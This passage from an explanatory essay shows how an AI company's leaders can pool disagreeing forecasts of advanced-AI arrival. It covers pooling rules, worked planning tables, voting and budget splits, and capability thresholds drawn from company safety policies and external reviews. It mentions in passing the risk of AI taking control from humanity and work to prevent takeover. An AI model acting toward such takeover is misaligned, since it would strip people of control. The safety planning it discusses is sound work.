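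When a decision mainly affects outsiders, the critics of the vote have the better argument, but it doesn't justify a veto. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler say only that the gentlemen's agreement doesn't justify the duel, not that the duel should be forbidden. A company can likewise refuse to count a spurious vote as a mandate and ask its leaders for a plan they can defend to one another.

### Asking for reasons as well as votes

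Before a major vote, the coordinator can ask each leader to rate the plan twice, once assuming the milestone comes by a stated date and once assuming it doesn't, and to explain both ratings. The coordinator can then calculate the forecast at which each leader's vote would change. For a leader who rates the plan +4 if the milestone comes in time and −1 if it doesn't, that forecast is 1 / (4 + 1) = 0.20, or a 20% chance. The calculation uses only the ratio between a leader's own ratings, so nobody has to compare one leader's points with another's.

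For faster security work, A and B assign values of +4 and −1. C thinks early arrival is unlikely but that a theft would be disastrous, and assigns values of +20 and −1.

| Leader | Supports the crash programme if the chance by end of 2030 is | Own forecast | Supports faster security if the chance by end of 2027 is | Own forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | above 0.67 | 0.90 | above 0.20 | 0.60 |
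| B | above 0.50 | 0.70 | above 0.20 | 0.30 |
| C | below 0.33 | 0.30 | above 0.048 | 0.05 |

All three leaders would vote for both plans, but no shared forecast could justify the crash programme to both A and C. On security, any chance above 0.20 would satisfy everyone, and both the linear pool (0.32) and the geometric pool (0.26) exceed that. The company can go ahead with the security work even though its leaders disagree widely about the date.

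The security plan would fail the strictest test, because A and B would oppose it if they believed C's forecast of 0.05. That test lets any one sceptic disqualify a vote, while the no-betting test accepts forecasts that nobody holds. The company's own pooled forecast is a sensible standard between the two tests, because the company will use it for planning anyway.

The leaders' reasons matter because a stated value often depends on an unstated forecast. E might have given early arrival a −2 because E cares more than D about safety, or because E doubts the company could make such a system safe in time, while D thinks it could. In the second case they disagree about a fact, and they can look for evidence as they would if they disagreed about dates.

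Leaders' reasons can also reveal opposed aims that no forecast would show. Suppose everyone knows that a programme will bring in money and give the company more influence over regulation. One leader supports it for the money and regrets the influence, and another supports it for the influence and regrets the money. Mongin would call their agreement spurious too. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler would accept it, because tastes can't be mistaken in the way forecasts can. Their rule seems better for a company, since ordinary compromises often work like this and can succeed without anyone being wrong.

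A vote that depends on opposed forecasts is also likely to lose support when new evidence arrives. If the evaluators' February 2027 report were as described earlier, C's chance for the end of 2030 would rise from 0.30 to 0.50. C would then expect −0.5 from the crash programme and want to cancel it, perhaps weeks after work had begun. The same report would raise every leader's forecast for the end of 2027, so all three would support the faster security work more strongly.

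## Turning the pooled forecast into a plan

A, B and C still have to decide how to spend the company's money. To keep the dispute about dates separate from disputes about values, suppose they agree on how useful each plan would be in each period and differ only in their forecasts.

Plan X puts nearly everything into faster security work and safety research on today's systems. Plan Z builds a theoretical research programme and trains new researchers, which takes years to pay off. Plan Y does some of both. The leaders have agreed on these scores, which depend on when the milestone arrives:

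| Plan | By end of 2027 | 2028 to 2030 | After 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Y | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| Z | 0 | 3 | 9 |

A expects Plan X to score (0.60 × 10) + (0.30 × 4) + (0.10 × 1) = 7.30. The same calculation for the other plans and forecasts gives these expected scores:

| Forecast | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.30 | 4.00 | 1.80 |
| B | 4.90 | 5.00 | 3.90 |
| C | 2.20 | 4.90 | 7.05 |
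| Linear pool | 4.80 | 4.63 | 4.25 |
| Geometric pool | 4.53 | 5.04 | 4.30 |

Each leader prefers a different plan, and so do the two pools. Because the leaders use the same scores, the linear pool's result for each plan is the average of their three results. It favors X over Y because A's 3.30-point preference for X is larger than B's and C's preferences for Y combined (0.10 and 2.70 points). The geometric pool favors Y because it gives more probability to 2028 to 2030, when Y does best.

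### Planning for a single date

X is the best choice under the linear pool's full forecast, because it does well enough in the 32% of cases where the milestone comes by the end of 2027 to make up for its poor results later. Planning for a single date leaves those cases out. The pool's cumulative forecast passes 50% in autumn 2029, and a manager who treated that median as the arrival date would choose Y, which scores highest from 2028 to 2030. A manager who planned for the most likely of the three periods would choose Z, because the pool gives "after 2030" a 37% chance.

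The mistake could do much more harm when setting the security deadline. If each leader spreads their probability for 2028 to 2030 evenly, the linear pool gives a 42% chance that the milestone arrives before the security work finishes at the end of 2028. The schedule looks safe because that date is about nine months before the median.

The philosopher Toby Ord makes the same point about government in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, using a forecast Kokotajlo gave for the same milestone that A, B and C forecast. It implied a 28% chance of arrival in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later still. Planning only for the most likely term would have ignored almost two-thirds of the forecast. Kokotajlo has since moved his dates earlier. Ord also warns officials against picking whichever credible date suits them. A mayor who hears that a nearby volcano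 has a 20% chance of erupting next year still has to plan for an eruption, even though it is unlikely.

### Does the choice survive a different formula?

Compared with Y, X gains eight points if the milestone comes by the end of 2027, loses four if it comes from 2028 to 2030 and loses three if it comes later. X is therefore the better of the two when

8 × (chance by end of 2027) > 4 × (chance for 2028 to 2030) + 3 × (chance after 2030)

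For both pools, this works out to about a 30% or 31% chance by the end of 2027. The linear pool's 32% is just above that, and the geometric pool's 26% is below it.

X's lead under the linear pool is fragile in other ways too. Y would rank first if C rounded 0.05 down to zero and moved the difference to "after 2030", or if the leaders scored X's best case at 9 instead of 10. When a choice is this close, a slightly slanted report can decide it. Another quick test is to leave out one leader at a time. X still ranks first without B or without C, but Z ranks first without A.

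The company can also ask how much it would lose by relying on the wrong formula. Choosing X would give up 0.51 points if the geometric pool is right, while choosing Y would give up 0.17 if the linear pool is right. Y is also the safest choice if one leader's forecast turns out to be exactly right, because at worst it would be 3.30 points behind the best plan, compared with 4.85 for X and 5.50 for Z. Y is therefore easier to defend if the company has to put everything into one plan.

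### Expected value and the case for early dates

Choosing the plan with the highest expected score uses everything the leaders forecast, including how strongly each forecast favors a plan. It also gives staff one set of probabilities for later decisions. But it relies on the scores, which nobody can check in advance.

People who work on AI safety often argue that effort matters more if advanced AI comes early. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) gives two reasons for this view: fewer people will have worked on the problem by then, and the risk that AI takes control from humanity will be higher. If A, B and C accepted the argument and raised every score for the first period by half, the geometric pool would switch to favoring X, 5.84 to 5.30. An increase of about 25% would be enough to cause the switch. But if they already had this argument in mind when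 they gave X a 10, raising the scores would count it twice.

Forethought replies that more time would let the community working on these problems grow and understand them better. The community has grown by 10% to 25% a year, and at that rate it would be two to six times as large after eight years. Forethought also estimates that a future without an AI takeover would be 30% to 50% more valuable if AI research became fully automated by 2035 instead of 2027. Someone who wants to prevent a takeover would therefore have to reduce the risk by 1.3 to 1.5 times as much in the 2027 case to do equal good.

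Forethought thinks researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well meet that standard. Funders probably can't, because new projects take time to absorb large sums. Other work to improve the future, such as preventing a small group from seizing power, probably matters most if there are more than ten years left.

Forethought published these rough estimates in January 2026 and deliberately left out how likely each date is. Those likelihoods have changed a lot since then, as the AI Futures forecasters' revisions show.

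Ord also recommends preparing for early arrival more than its probability alone would justify, but suspects that people who already work on AI risk may be overdoing it. Ord's example is a book that needs five years to have an effect, which keeps 80% of its expected value because Ord sees a one-in-five chance that AI transforms the world before then. This reasoning depends heavily on Ord's forecast, which has a median of 2038. The linear pool of A, B and C puts the chance of their milestone within five years at 63% or more. If reaching the milestone would make the book worthless, the book would keep at most 37% of its expected value. To be as worthwhile as a project that has its effect immediately, it would have to be almost three times as valuable before that discount.

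### Voting on the plans

If each leader votes for one plan, the result is a three-way tie between X, Y and Z, and whoever breaks the tie decides. Voting on two plans at a time works better because it produces a winner. Y beats X with the votes of B and C, and beats Z with the votes of A and B.

A vote needs no pooling rule, and A can't gain anything by exaggerating a probability, because the ballot records only an order of preference. Leaders may also find it easier to accept a plan they voted on than one produced by a formula. But the vote gives B's preference for Y over X, worth 0.10 points, the same weight as A's preference for X over Y, worth 3.30 points. It also leaves the company without a forecast for its next decision. And a unanimous vote can be spurious if the leaders' values differ as well as their forecasts.

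Leaders can also lie about their rankings. Suppose A pretends to like Y least. Then Z beats Y with the votes of A and C, Y still beats X, and X still beats Z, so every plan loses to another. If the chair first puts Y against Z and then the winner against X, A's favorite, X, wins. To prevent this, the board could choose the order of the votes at random after the leaders have submitted their rankings, though that order might still favor A.

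### Dividing the budget

The company can split its money among several plans. In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), defended splitting a budget among rival views. A *worldview* here is a set of debatable beliefs that favors a certain kind of giving, such as help for the global poor or for farm animals. *Worldview diversification* means putting substantial money behind each worldview that the giver finds highly plausible.

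The argument against splitting money among worldviews is that one may be far better than the rest. Even a 1% chance that a cause does 10,000 times as much good per dollar as the others could justify giving it everything. Karnofsky's argument for splitting holds only if it is very uncertain which worldview is best and returns to spending on any one of them diminish strongly.

Karnofsky suggests that, beyond a certain point, ten times as much money might do only twice as much good. Suppose one of ten causes is five times as good as each of the others. Giving one share of the money to each cause produces 5 + 9 = 14 units of good, while giving all ten shares to the best cause produces 5 × 2 = 10.

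The same approach works for plans A, B and C if their benefits can be added together. The table compares putting the whole budget into one plan with giving each plan a third. In the last row, returns diminish moderately, so a plan given a third of the budget achieves 58% of its full score.

| Use of the budget | By end of 2027 | 2028 to 2030 | After 2030 | Expected, linear pool | Expected, geometric pool |
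|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on X | 10 | 4 | 1 | 4.80 | 4.53 |
| All on Y | 2 | 8 | 4 | 4.63 | 5.04 |
| Thirds, constant returns | 4 | 5 | 4.7 | 4.56 | 4.62 |
| Thirds, diminishing returns | 6.9 | 8.7 | 8.1 | 7.90 | 8.01 |

With constant returns, the split can't beat the best single plan on average, but it protects against bad outcomes. Its worst result is 4, compared with 1 for X and 2 for Y. With diminishing returns, the split is much better than any single plan. It beats the best one whenever a third of the money achieves more than about 36% of a plan's full score.

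Splitting the budget also makes the choice of pooling rule less important. With the returns in the last row, the best shares for X, Y and Z are 37%, 34% and 29% under the linear pool, and 32%, 39% and 29% under the geometric pool. Changing the rule moves about 5% of the budget instead of replacing the whole plan.

Some spending can't be divided this way. A security project with a third of its staff might finish years late, and the company can't sign a third of a data-centre lease. If a third of the money achieved only 20% of each plan's score, the split would score less than 3. The company should first pay in full for anything that would be useless half finished, then divide the rest.

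The organization still has to decide how large each worldview's share should be. Karnofsky had no detailed formula for this in 2016. In *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy*, Karnofsky (2018) proposed considering how much credence each worldview deserves, how much value is at stake if it is right, and what people with the different views would have agreed was fair.

That last idea comes from a thought experiment. Suppose A, B and C had to agree on a spending rule before knowing which of them would control the money. Each might agree to share the money, because whoever controlled it would give up some of what they wanted, but the other two would get much more than they otherwise would. The argument is weaker for a dispute about dates than for one about values, because one leader's forecast will eventually prove closer to the truth.

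### Acting when a capability appears

A company can also commit to taking a particular step once AI gains a particular ability, whenever that happens. A and C can agree that model weights need protection from foreign states once AI can do most of the company's research, even if A expects this next year and C expects it in the 2030s. In September 2023, Anthropic published the first safety framework built on such thresholds, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

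These commitments can take effect quickly. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have hacking abilities that its safety framework classes as "critical", and limited the model to more secure research environments. Computing power for training experiments on models like Astra fell by 59% the following week. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) adds that a rise in experiments on other models offset about 85% of that drop, probably because researchers moved their work. So a threshold that covers one model may do little to slow the company as a whole.

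It can also be hard to tell whether AI has reached a threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets one for automated AI research. Anthropic would meet this threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It would also do so if it were to "observe or expect" AI progress at twice the rate there would be without much help from AI, with automation plausibly a substantial cause. At twice the rate, two years' progress would take one year, so if computing power and better algorithms together normally bring a ninefold gain in a year, the gain would be 81-fold.

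In November 2026, people who had studied the evidence reached different conclusions about this threshold within a week:

- On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. Anthropic's own report in August had put the acceleration below the required factor of two.
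- On 6 November, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's newer evidence that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it.
- On 9 November, Anthropic said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet it, though it was uncertain.
- On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

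*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that the last two statements are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other is about where Anthropic's research is heading. METR's judgment about July was also a close call. METR calculated that figures in the private version of Anthropic's report implied a factor of 1.97, and most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking the models hadn't yet crossed the threshold.

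More data might not have settled the matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine it. So A and C could agree on a threshold today and still disagree later about whether AI had reached it. Naming the judges in advance, as the company did for its milestone, would help.

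The words "or expect" also make the threshold depend on a forecast. Anthropic has good reason to include them, because test results show faster progress only after the research behind it has happened, and Anthropic has admitted that it noticed a significant past acceleration only after it occurred. But if A, B and C adopted the same wording, they would have to pool their forecasts to decide whether the company had met the threshold.

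The invented company has the same problem with its security work, which takes two years. If it starts the work only when AI matches top experts, its weights will be exposed for two years. It needs an earlier warning sign than the Automated Coder, which B thinks could arrive in the same year as expert-level AI. Anthropic's policy also suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible.

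*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind sets thresholds for dangerous abilities and uses forecasts of when AI will reach them to decide when to prepare its defences. The approach assumes that abilities won't jump suddenly when computing power and research effort grow gradually. But if AI speeds up research, even gradual growth could happen in very little calendar time.

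A company can also change a threshold before or after reaching it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since its previous report. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it won't promise to follow alone. GovAI, an AI governance research organization, thinks that being honest about these limits is, on balance, better than leaving commitments in place that a company won't follow. That seems right, but a board that wants a threshold to bind its successors will need something the company can't rewrite on its own, such as a contract or a law.

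Companies can also act without a detailed rule. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that on 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Such a pause can limit misuse by customers, but by itself it doesn't protect the models' weights from theft.

For A, B and C, thresholds work best alongside a forecast. They can use the forecast to decide when to begin slow work, such as security, and thresholds to decide when to take steps that need only days, such as restricting access to a model.

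### What AI companies have published

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company aimed to build an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. He added, "We may totally fail at this goal", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*.

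On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had achieved the first goal. It defined the intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The AI researcher due in 2028 would also be able to choose its own research questions, according to Fortune (2026).

Unlike Anthropic's early-2027 prediction, these dates are goals, so they may not match what the company thinks is most likely. A company may set a goal it will probably miss, to motivate staff, or one it is nearly sure to reach.

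Google DeepMind's published planning assumption is less specific. Shah and colleagues, who include Shane Legg, are "highly uncertain" about dates but find it plausible that powerful AI will exist by 2030. They mostly consider systems that match the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Because there may be little time, they want an "anytime" approach of safety measures that developers can quickly add to current systems. They prefer this even though some slower approaches might offer stronger theoretical guarantees.

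A, B and C could all sign a statement that their own milestone is "plausible by 2030", since even C gives it a 30% chance by the end of that year. The statement is useful for ruling out a plan like Z, which scores nothing if AI comes very early. But it can't be used to choose between X and Y, because it covers both C's 30% and A's 90%.

None of these statements explains how a company combined its leaders' forecasts, so A, B and C will have to write their own procedure. OpenAI gives dates without probabilities, and Google DeepMind describes its assumption only as "plausible". Anthropic's November decision relied on expectations about future models, but its filing doesn't specify which models, how much acceleration it expects or when. Zinner notes that the material Anthropic kept METR from publishing included forecasts for future models. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic averaged several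 people's forecasts, used a model or relied on one person's judgment.

### A record sheet

Anthropic's archive of past safety goals is a useful model for recording decisions. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the goal's original wording, the target date of 1 January 2027, the company's "moderate confidence" of success and the completion date of 6 October, so readers can compare the result with what Anthropic expected. A probability would have been better than "moderate confidence" because it can be scored against the outcome.

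A, B and C could fill in one page for each major decision:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Question | When will AI match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, as judged by the 200-task test? |
| Assumption | Nobody deliberately slows AI development |
| Forecasts, December 2026 | A: 0.60, 0.30, 0.10. B: 0.30, 0.40, 0.30. C: 0.05, 0.25, 0.70 |
| Evidence | All three know about the unreleased model |
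| Rule | Geometric pool of the three periods, without extremizing, because the aim is accuracy and the leaders share their evidence |
| Weights | Equal |
| Pooled forecast | 0.26, 0.39, 0.35 |
| Expected scores | X 4.53, Y 5.04, Z 4.30 |
| Check | The linear pool prefers X by 0.17 |
| Decision | Plan Y |
| What would change it | A pooled chance above about 31% for the end of 2027, or new scores for the plans |
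| Review date | 1 July 2027 |

This example gives the whole budget to Y to keep the sheet simple. A company that split its budget would record the shares and its estimate of how quickly returns diminish. If the plan depended on the chance of a pause or a new law, the sheet would need forecasts for those too.

### When to revise the plan

The company should review its plan on the date it has set, even if nothing dramatic has happened, because the absence of news is also evidence. If the milestone hasn't arrived by the end of June 2027, and each leader had spread their probability for 2027 evenly over the year, the geometric pool's probability that it arrives in the rest of that year would fall to 15%. The leaders should also score the plans again, since six months of work would have changed what each plan could still achieve.

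An earlier review makes sense if a leader can name new evidence that might change the decision. To avoid going back and forth over small changes, the company could switch plans only if another plan beats the current one under both pools by more than the loss from switching. Suppose that loss is half a point. In December 2026 the company would keep Y, because X is ahead only under the linear pool, and by just 0.17.

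But once the leaders updated on the evaluators' February 2027 report, X would beat Y by about two points under either pool, so the company would switch to X without waiting for July.

Whenever the company revises the plan, it should add a new sheet and keep the old one unchanged. Anthropic does something similar with its safety policy, publishing dated versions with the changes marked. If A, B and C change the 200-task test halfway through 2027, they should open a new question instead of comparing the changed test's results with their old forecasts.
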